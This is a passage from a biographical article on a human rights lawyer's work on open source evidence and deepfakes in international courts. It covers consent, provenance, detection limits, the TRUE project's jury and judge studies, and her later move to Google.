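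Mass archiving conflicts with another principle of human rights work, informed consent. WITNESS's *Centering the Source in Open Source Investigation* (2021) argues that researchers should get this consent from the people who made the footage, and shouldn't treat "user-generated content" as free to take. It adds that analysts receive nearly all the credit and most of the money. Researchers who use a program to copy a million posts can't ask everyone who made them for consent, and an investigator can't ask a soldier who has boasted of a killing, because he would delete the post.

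One compromise would be to copy posts first, keep the archive closed, and ask the person who filmed before publishing anything or giving it to a court. That would deal with part of the objection. But people delete posts for good reasons, including fear of arrest, and may not know that a stranger has kept a copy. A leak could also do great harm, because an archive of faces, names and places would be valuable to the government it incriminates.

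The legal authority for private archives is also uncertain. Vazquez Llorente notes in her 2023 article that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, exempts journalists from some of its requirements. But an organisation that collects evidence for prosecutors isn't clearly doing journalism.

Platforms still seem to have no general legal duty to keep evidence of atrocities. Since 2022 an EU regulation has required companies to keep terrorist content for six months after removing it, but many films of atrocities don't count as terrorist content, and six months is short compared with the delays Human Rights Watch describes. In December 2025 the ICC prosecution issued a policy on crimes involving digital technology. According to Digital Watch's *International Criminal Court (ICC) issues policy on cyber-enabled crimes*, the policy touches on collecting and assessing evidence but doesn't expand the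 court's jurisdiction. A prosecutor's policy can't compel a platform to keep anything, so private archives still do much of the work of preserving evidence.

### The same posts, used to prevent violence

The day after Vazquez Llorente's article on private groups appeared, Opinio Juris published her conversation with Vidhya Ramalingam, the founder of Moonshot, a company that counters violent extremism and other harms online. Both pieces were part of a symposium on fairness and diversity in open source investigations. *"Fair Game"?* (Ramalingam and Vazquez Llorente, 2023) compares two professions whose members use much of the same information but rarely talk to each other.

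Human rights investigators read a violent post as possible proof of what someone did, while Moonshot reads it as a sign of what someone might do and tries to change that person's mind. This gives the two professions different attitudes to consent. In its early years, Moonshot ran what it called "trojan" ads, which looked like extremist content but led people who clicked on them to arguments against extremism. The ads increased engagement substantially, but Moonshot banned the method. Ramalingam had come to see potential perpetrators as often deeply vulnerable, and to think that an intervention is unlikely to work unless the person agrees to it. The company now checks that people can see what a service offers and on what terms.

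Investigations can't depend on a suspect's consent, so Vazquez Llorente relies on due process to protect suspects. She objects to organisations that publicly accuse people by name before any legal proceedings, because everyone is entitled to be presumed innocent. In her view, ethical practice requires considering possible harm to both sides.

The difference over consent is smaller than it looks. Moonshot finds people through what they post, share and search for, so it studies their behaviour before it asks them anything. Ramalingam's safeguards at that stage are internal and external reviews, and tests of whether the work is necessary and proportionate. These are close to the standards Vazquez Llorente wants human rights groups to adopt.

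Both also worry about bias. Ramalingam says Moonshot never uses ethnicity, religion or gender to decide who is at risk, and points out that governments have used open source methods to watch Muslim communities in the name of counter-terrorism. Vazquez Llorente is more concerned about outsiders who verify a video correctly but misunderstand the event. If they rush to publish to get into the news, they can spread misinformation about the people they meant to help.

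Her criticism comes from inside the field. She says she has worked in or with the prosecution, the defence and victims' lawyers in cases of international crimes. She took up open source methods early because some of her teams couldn't reach protest sites or secret prisons. Platforms had not yet cracked down on false accounts, and the Berkeley Protocol, the UN-backed guidance on online investigations, did not exist. She now wants funders to question investigators' methods, the public to demand less sensational coverage, and prosecutors and UN investigators to look harder at how an organisation obtained its material. Prosecutors and UN investigators probably have the most leverage, since an organisation that hopes to see its evidence in court has to satisfy them first.

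## Generative AI at WITNESS and the move to Google

For most of her career, Vazquez Llorente had worked on getting real footage to people who could use it, but from 2023 she wrote increasingly about realistic synthetic media. Synthetic media are images, audio or video that someone has made or altered artificially, especially with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that convincingly shows a person saying or doing something they did not, although many writers, including Vazquez Llorente, also use the word for realistic fakes in general. The word comes from a Reddit group whose members in 2017 were trading videos with celebrities' faces swapped into them.

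### The argument of "Deepfakes in the Dock"

Vazquez Llorente's winter 2024 article for the American Bar Association magazine begins with the 1869 fraud trial of William Mumler, a Boston engraver who sold portraits in which the sitters' dead relatives appeared as ghosts. Many of his customers had lost family in the American Civil War. He had probably reused glass plates that still held an earlier image. At the trial, another photographer showed how the trick worked by producing a picture of a client with the ghost of Abraham Lincoln, but the court acquitted Mumler. Vazquez Llorente concludes that people trust pictures that fit what they already believe, and that showing forgery is easy doesn't prove that a particular picture was forged.

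By 2024 two techniques had made forgery much easier. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network generates images and another classifies them as real or fake, and the first improves with each round. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise that has been added to pictures, until it can make new pictures from noise. Vazquez Llorente thought generative adversarial networks were better for faces and diffusion models were better for textures and settings. Settings matter more than faces in many atrocity cases, because the dispute may be about a bombed building.

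She expects investigators of core international crimes to receive more fakes than they can sort. The ICC prosecutor can't set the material aside, because it may contain exonerating evidence. She also expects guilty people to go free because judges will come to doubt authentic footage. This is a form of the liar's dividend, a term from the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron for the benefit a wrongdoer gains when awareness of deepfakes makes it easier to dismiss real footage as fake. She considers it a larger threat than fakes that people believe.

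Her evidence comes from politics. In late 2018, the office of Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, released a video of him, partly to counter rumours about his health. The opposition called it a deepfake, and an attempted coup followed. Experts never fully agreed about the video, but it was probably genuine. In Myanmar in 2021, a former chief minister confessed on camera to giving Aung San Suu Kyi gold and cash. The confession was more likely made under duress than generated by AI. These cases show that suspicion of a fake can do damage even when there isn't one. But no court had to rule on either video, and the article cites no wrongful acquittal.

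### Three remedies and their limits

Vazquez Llorente asks the ICC to invest in provenance, detection and forensic expertise, and warns that none will be enough alone.

Provenance is the origin of a piece of media and its history of changes. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), of which WITNESS is a member. A camera or editing program that follows the standard attaches a record, called content credentials, of where the file came from and what has changed since. It signs the record digitally so that software can detect later tampering. For trials, Vazquez Llorente prefers controlled capture, the method behind the eyeWitness app, because it also maintains the chain of custody. Either method helps only if the people filming use it. A picture without credentials isn't necessarily fake, since it may come from an ordinary phone.

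Vazquez Llorente doubted that the International Criminal Court could build and maintain its own detection tools, and suggested that it partner with companies. At the time, a tool that detected fakes made with one company's software could miss those made with another's. For speech, general detectors were about as accurate as human listeners, while a detector trained on one person's voice, such as President Zelensky's, could reach 99% accuracy. These figures are for tools from 2022 and 2023 and are now out of date.

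Her reasons for caution have lasted better. Most detectors had been trained on faces, but someone trying to mislead a war crimes investigation might add illegal ammunition to a picture of a civilian area. Noise, low resolution and languages other than English reduced accuracy. Social media platforms compress pictures, which removes traces that detectors use. Samples of people's faces and voices would improve the tools, but could endanger those people if a hostile government obtained the samples.

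Even a good detector can't certify that a recording is authentic. It can miss a forgery if the forger used a method it wasn't trained on, changed only a few frames or the voice-over, or edited the file without AI. WITNESS had faced this problem in Sudan. It received two audio files and a video from the official channels of the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, or of its leader, whom many believed to be dead. None of the forensic experts it consulted found signs of AI manipulation, but they could not rule out ordinary editing, and their models were less accurate for languages other than English.

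She therefore wants detectors to do the first sorting and people to decide what is authentic. The ICC would need better-trained analysts and judges, experts on loan from governments and companies, and expert witnesses who can explain a digital signature in court. Reliance on companies has since become riskier. The prosecutor's office was working with Microsoft when she wrote. The United States later sanctioned several ICC judges and prosecution staff, and the threat of more sanctions led the court to replace Microsoft's office software with a European open source product, as McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen (2026) report in *New evidence, new challenges*.

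### Doubt as a burden on the people who film

In June 2024 Vazquez Llorente returned to the subject with Yvonne McDermott Rees, a law professor at Swansea University who also publishes as Yvonne McDermott. McDermott Rees leads TRUE, a research project on how deepfakes affect trust in user-generated evidence. The project was due to run from 2022 to 2027, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Study to probe how deepfakes undermine video evidence credibility* (2021).

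*Truth, Trust, and AI*, their article in Just Security, describes two habits of mind that weaken evidence. "Plausible deniability" is the liar's dividend in use, as when a government caught on film says that AI made the film. "Plausible believability" is when supporters of a cause accept a realistic fake because it confirms what they think, much as Mumler's customers did. People may also give up trying to tell true from false, which the technologist Aviv Ovadya has called "reality apathy".

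A government can call a video fake in one sentence, but the group that filmed it may need weeks to verify it, which costs money and can be dangerous. WITNESS heard about this loss of trust from grassroots organisations in Latin America, Africa, South-East Asia and the United States. Vazquez Llorente and McDermott Rees call the result a form of "epistemic injustice", in which people are often believed least when they have the least power.

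WITNESS's practical response was the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists, fact-checkers and human rights defenders with forensic experts who examine suspect files for free. By June 2024 the pilot had run for over a year and received suspected audio fakes from Sudan, Nigeria, Venezuela, India and Mexico. The article doesn't include how many files the experts examined or how often they reached a firm answer, so it is hard to judge whether volunteers could meet the demand.

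### The photo of Stanislav Tarasov

TRUE had meanwhile reviewed international and domestic cases and found that lawyers challenged user-generated evidence in many ways but seldom suggested that AI had made it. The main exception that Vazquez Llorente and McDermott Rees discuss is *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, before the European Court of Human Rights.

The evidence included a photo of a Russian soldier, Stanislav Tarasov, from his profile on the social network VK. Investigators had used it to place him and his unit at Pavlovka, a site of artillery attacks from Russia into Ukraine in 2014. But there were two versions of the photo, and only one showed the number 758 on a tank behind him. Russia argued that this and other details suggested the photo was fake. It said that a faint halo around the soldier "may indicate montage", and that the column of tanks might be copies of a single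 vehicle.

The explanation was that Tarasov had replaced his own profile picture with a version that lacked the number. In November 2022 the court noted this and held that Russia's remaining "indications of 'potential' fakery" fell well short of establishing fabrication.

One of the photos had been edited, so a detector that flagged it would have been right, but a judge who relied on that result alone could have discarded good evidence. The history of the two files settled the question. The case supports Vazquez Llorente's emphasis on provenance, though the dispute concerned conventional editing and predated recent image generators.

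Vazquez Llorente and McDermott Rees also mention Guy Reffitt, a defendant in the trials over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. His lawyer suggested that evidence against him might be a deepfake, and the jury convicted him in March 2022. Their account is more cautious than "Deepfakes in the Dock", published months earlier. They still think the easy dismissal of real footage is probably the greater danger, but they present this as a hypothesis for TRUE to test.

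A stricter legal standard for admitting videos might keep out fakes, but it would also keep out real videos by people who can't afford experts. As a middle way, they suggest that judges publish guidelines on what should accompany a video, such as its metadata, its chain of custody, and how and where someone found it. In the United States, a federal committee considered changing the rules themselves in November 2024, with a draft Rule 901(c), according to NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025). A party alleging AI fabrication would first have to show that a jury could reasonably find it. Only then would the other side face an extra test for admission, so a lawyer couldn't exclude a video merely by calling it a deepfake.

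### A guide for judges

A month before the article, a group that included both authors published *Evaluating Digital Open Source Imagery: A Guide for Judges and Fact-Finders*, which explains how to assess open source pictures and videos. The guide came out on 20 May 2024 in English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Ukrainian. The partners were WITNESS, TRUE, Queen Mary University of London, the Open Society Justice Initiative, Mnemonic, the Hertie School's Centre for Fundamental Rights, and human rights centres at Essex, Berkeley and Oxford.

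The guide covers authenticity, metadata, source, place and time in turn. For each, it defines the terms, explains what investigators do and where their techniques fail, and ends with a box of key points. Vazquez Llorente, Zarmsky and Murray (2024), who introduced it in *Evaluating Digital Open Source Imagery*, stress corroboration and say that online material should complement traditional evidence. They add that an inauthentic image may still have value as evidence. The edited photo of Tarasov, for example, could have been used to show that he was hiding his unit. Counsel's *Can't believe your eyes*, by co-authors of the guide, gives another reason for writing it, which is that lawyers might leave out important footage for fear of a challenge.

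The guide has reached at least some of its readers. In UKRI's *Can deepfakes undermine justice?*, Nataliya Antonyuk, a judge of Ukraine's Supreme Court, says TRUE's research has given judges there a clear view of the strengths and weaknesses of user-generated evidence. UKRI, the British research agency, funds the project, and its page does not show whether judges now assess such evidence better.

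### What jurors and judges have worried about

TRUE's results so far suggest that courts face a different problem from the one Vazquez Llorente feared most. In September 2023 the project staged a mock trial around a real video from Yemen. According to Swansea University's *TRUE project holds landmark mock trial to test jurors' trust*, the video appeared to show a second airstrike as rescuers tried to pull someone from the rubble. The investigative group Bellingcat had verified it, but it was uncertain who had filmed it.

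The mock jurors generally accepted the video as authentic because they trusted the expert witness, as Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht explain in *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*. Deepfakes were not central to their discussions. The jurors were more troubled that the person who filmed it could not testify, and they spent most of their time on whether the evidence proved guilt. In another TRUE study, people who watched real footage from Syria did not start out disbelieving it. Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht report in *Trust in Evidence in an Era of Deepfakes* that these viewers checked background voices, bystanders and video quality.

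In a third experiment, researchers gave people feedback on how well they had spotted deepfakes. The feedback did not make them more accurate, but it did make them more inclined to think that later videos were fake. The public education that Vazquez Llorente and McDermott Rees recommend could therefore increase the doubt it is meant to reduce if the training is badly designed.

McDermott and colleagues interviewed 12 ICC judges, 11 sitting and one recently retired, between October 2022 and March 2025. The judges did not see AI as a major threat to the use of such evidence either, and they expected to reject unsupported claims that it was fake. "It's not about all doubt, it's about reasonable doubt," one said. They disagreed about who should prove what. One would make the party relying on a video prove that it is real, while another would ask for proof only once there was doubt. Only one of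 the 12 wanted new rules on admissibility.

The court's practice gives their confidence some support. In *Al Hassan*, a 2024 judgment about crimes in Mali, the defence challenged videos that nobody had formally authenticated. The judges relied on them after a witness and a geolocation expert had identified the places, another expert had analysed the metadata, and authenticated videos had shown similar scenes. A year later, in *Yekatom and Ngaïssona*, the court refused to attribute Facebook messages to the account owner without further proof that he had sent them. The Yemen jurors had a similar concern about who was behind the material.

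But some of the judges interviewed knew little about deepfakes. Three had not come across the word before, and two of those first learned about the subject from the researchers' paperwork. The interviewers reassured one judge that it would be rather difficult to make a very convincing fake of the kind of video used in these trials. That was reasonable at the time, but it is quickly becoming outdated. Vazquez Llorente sits on TRUE's advisory board, so TRUE isn't fully independent of her, though its findings give little support to her prediction of wrongful acquittals.

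Courts outside the ICC have dealt with both the deepfake defence and actual deepfakes. Jenkins and her co-authors, writing before June 2025, knew of a few attempts to use the defence, including one by Tesla's lawyers about an interview with Elon Musk. All had failed, and none was in an atrocity trial. CivAI's *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts* also notes that defence lawyers have begun to use the argument. In 2025, plaintiffs in Alameda County, California, submitted a deepfake of witness testimony. The judge threw out the case and sanctioned them, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2025), though other fakes may have gone undetected.

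The liar's dividend seems to work better in politics than in court. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found experimentally that politicians may succeed in discrediting genuine footage by calling it fake. A politician can make the claim and move on, but in court the other side can call an expert. Even so, the small number of deepfake defences may understate the effect of doubt, because a review of court cases can't include videos that cautious prosecutors never used.

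### Fakes that people and models miss

The quality of the fakes has changed most since 2024. For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photos of the kind people submit in civil disputes, such as photos of dented cars and spoiled food. They had six image generators each make a counterpart of every photo, 1,200 fakes in all, and asked 136 members of the public and four general-purpose AI models which pictures were real.

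The people were right 64.8% of the time overall. On the two strongest generators, they did no better than guessing, scoring 48.5% on Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image and 51.0% on Flux-2-Max. The AI models never labeled a real photo as fake, but on average they detected only 5.9% of the fakes from Google's generator.

At those rates, a negative result proves little. Suppose 500 of 1,000 photos are fakes from that generator. The models would flag about 30 of the fakes and pass the other 470, along with all 500 real photos. A photo that passed would have about a 52% chance of being real, compared with 50% before the test. A flagged photo would almost certainly be fake, so the models are of some use for the sorting Vazquez Llorente had in mind. Running a second model would add little, because the four tended to make the same mistakes.

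The study did not cover video or specialised detectors, which may do much better. Newer models have since replaced the four it tested. A photo of a dented car also gives investigators less context to check than a film of an attack. Still, the result makes the Tarasov case less reassuring in one respect. The European court expected Russia to offer more than hints of fakery, but a good modern fake may contain no visible hints, so even an honest defendant who knows the picture is false may have none to point to.

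Tan and colleagues recommend combining trained human review, AI screening and C2PA credentials, which is close to what Vazquez Llorente proposed in 2024, but they did not test the credentials. McDermott and colleagues doubt that credentials will soon reach the places that need them, because phones with built-in verification are likely to cost more and people in conflict zones may be unable to afford them. People also prefer to share videos through apps they already know, and platforms can strip the metadata. McDermott and colleagues expect most important evidence to come from ordinary phone cameras for many years. For that material, courts will still depend on corroboration and on finding the person who filmed it.

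### Associate director, then Google

WITNESS promoted Vazquez Llorente around the time of these publications. "Deepfakes in the Dock", which cites events up to late October 2023, gives her title as head of law and policy. By 20 May 2024 she was Associate Director, Technology Threats and Opportunities. According to her Just Security author page, in that job she led a team on generative AI and deepfakes, and brought governments, technology companies and grassroots groups together on AI policy.

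She has been a trustee of The Guardian Foundation, a charity that supports journalism, since 12 February 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees THE GUARDIAN FOUNDATION*. Besides advising TRUE, she has served on the policy steering committee of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and civil society groups. Grupo BCC says that she received the Aspen Institute's AI Reporting Award in 2024 and that *Forbes* named her one of the world's most influential people under 30, but it gives no year for the *Forbes* listing.

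By April 2026 the same speakers' bureau listed her as Europe lead on AI policy and governance for Google's Centers of Excellence. According to its page, she helps shape the company's public policy on AI, develops views on regulation and anticipates technical developments in AI governance. The page gives no start date, and Google seems not to have announced the appointment publicly. But she probably supplied the text herself, because a sentence about WITNESS is partly in the first person ("where I led a team"). Her Just Security page still listed her WITNESS job in August 2026, most likely because nobody had updated it.

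She moved from an organisation that lobbies technology companies to a company that makes one of the image generators whose images people found hardest to detect. She doesn't appear to have made any signed or quoted public statement of Google's position on synthetic media, and the articles she wrote at WITNESS can't be taken as one.
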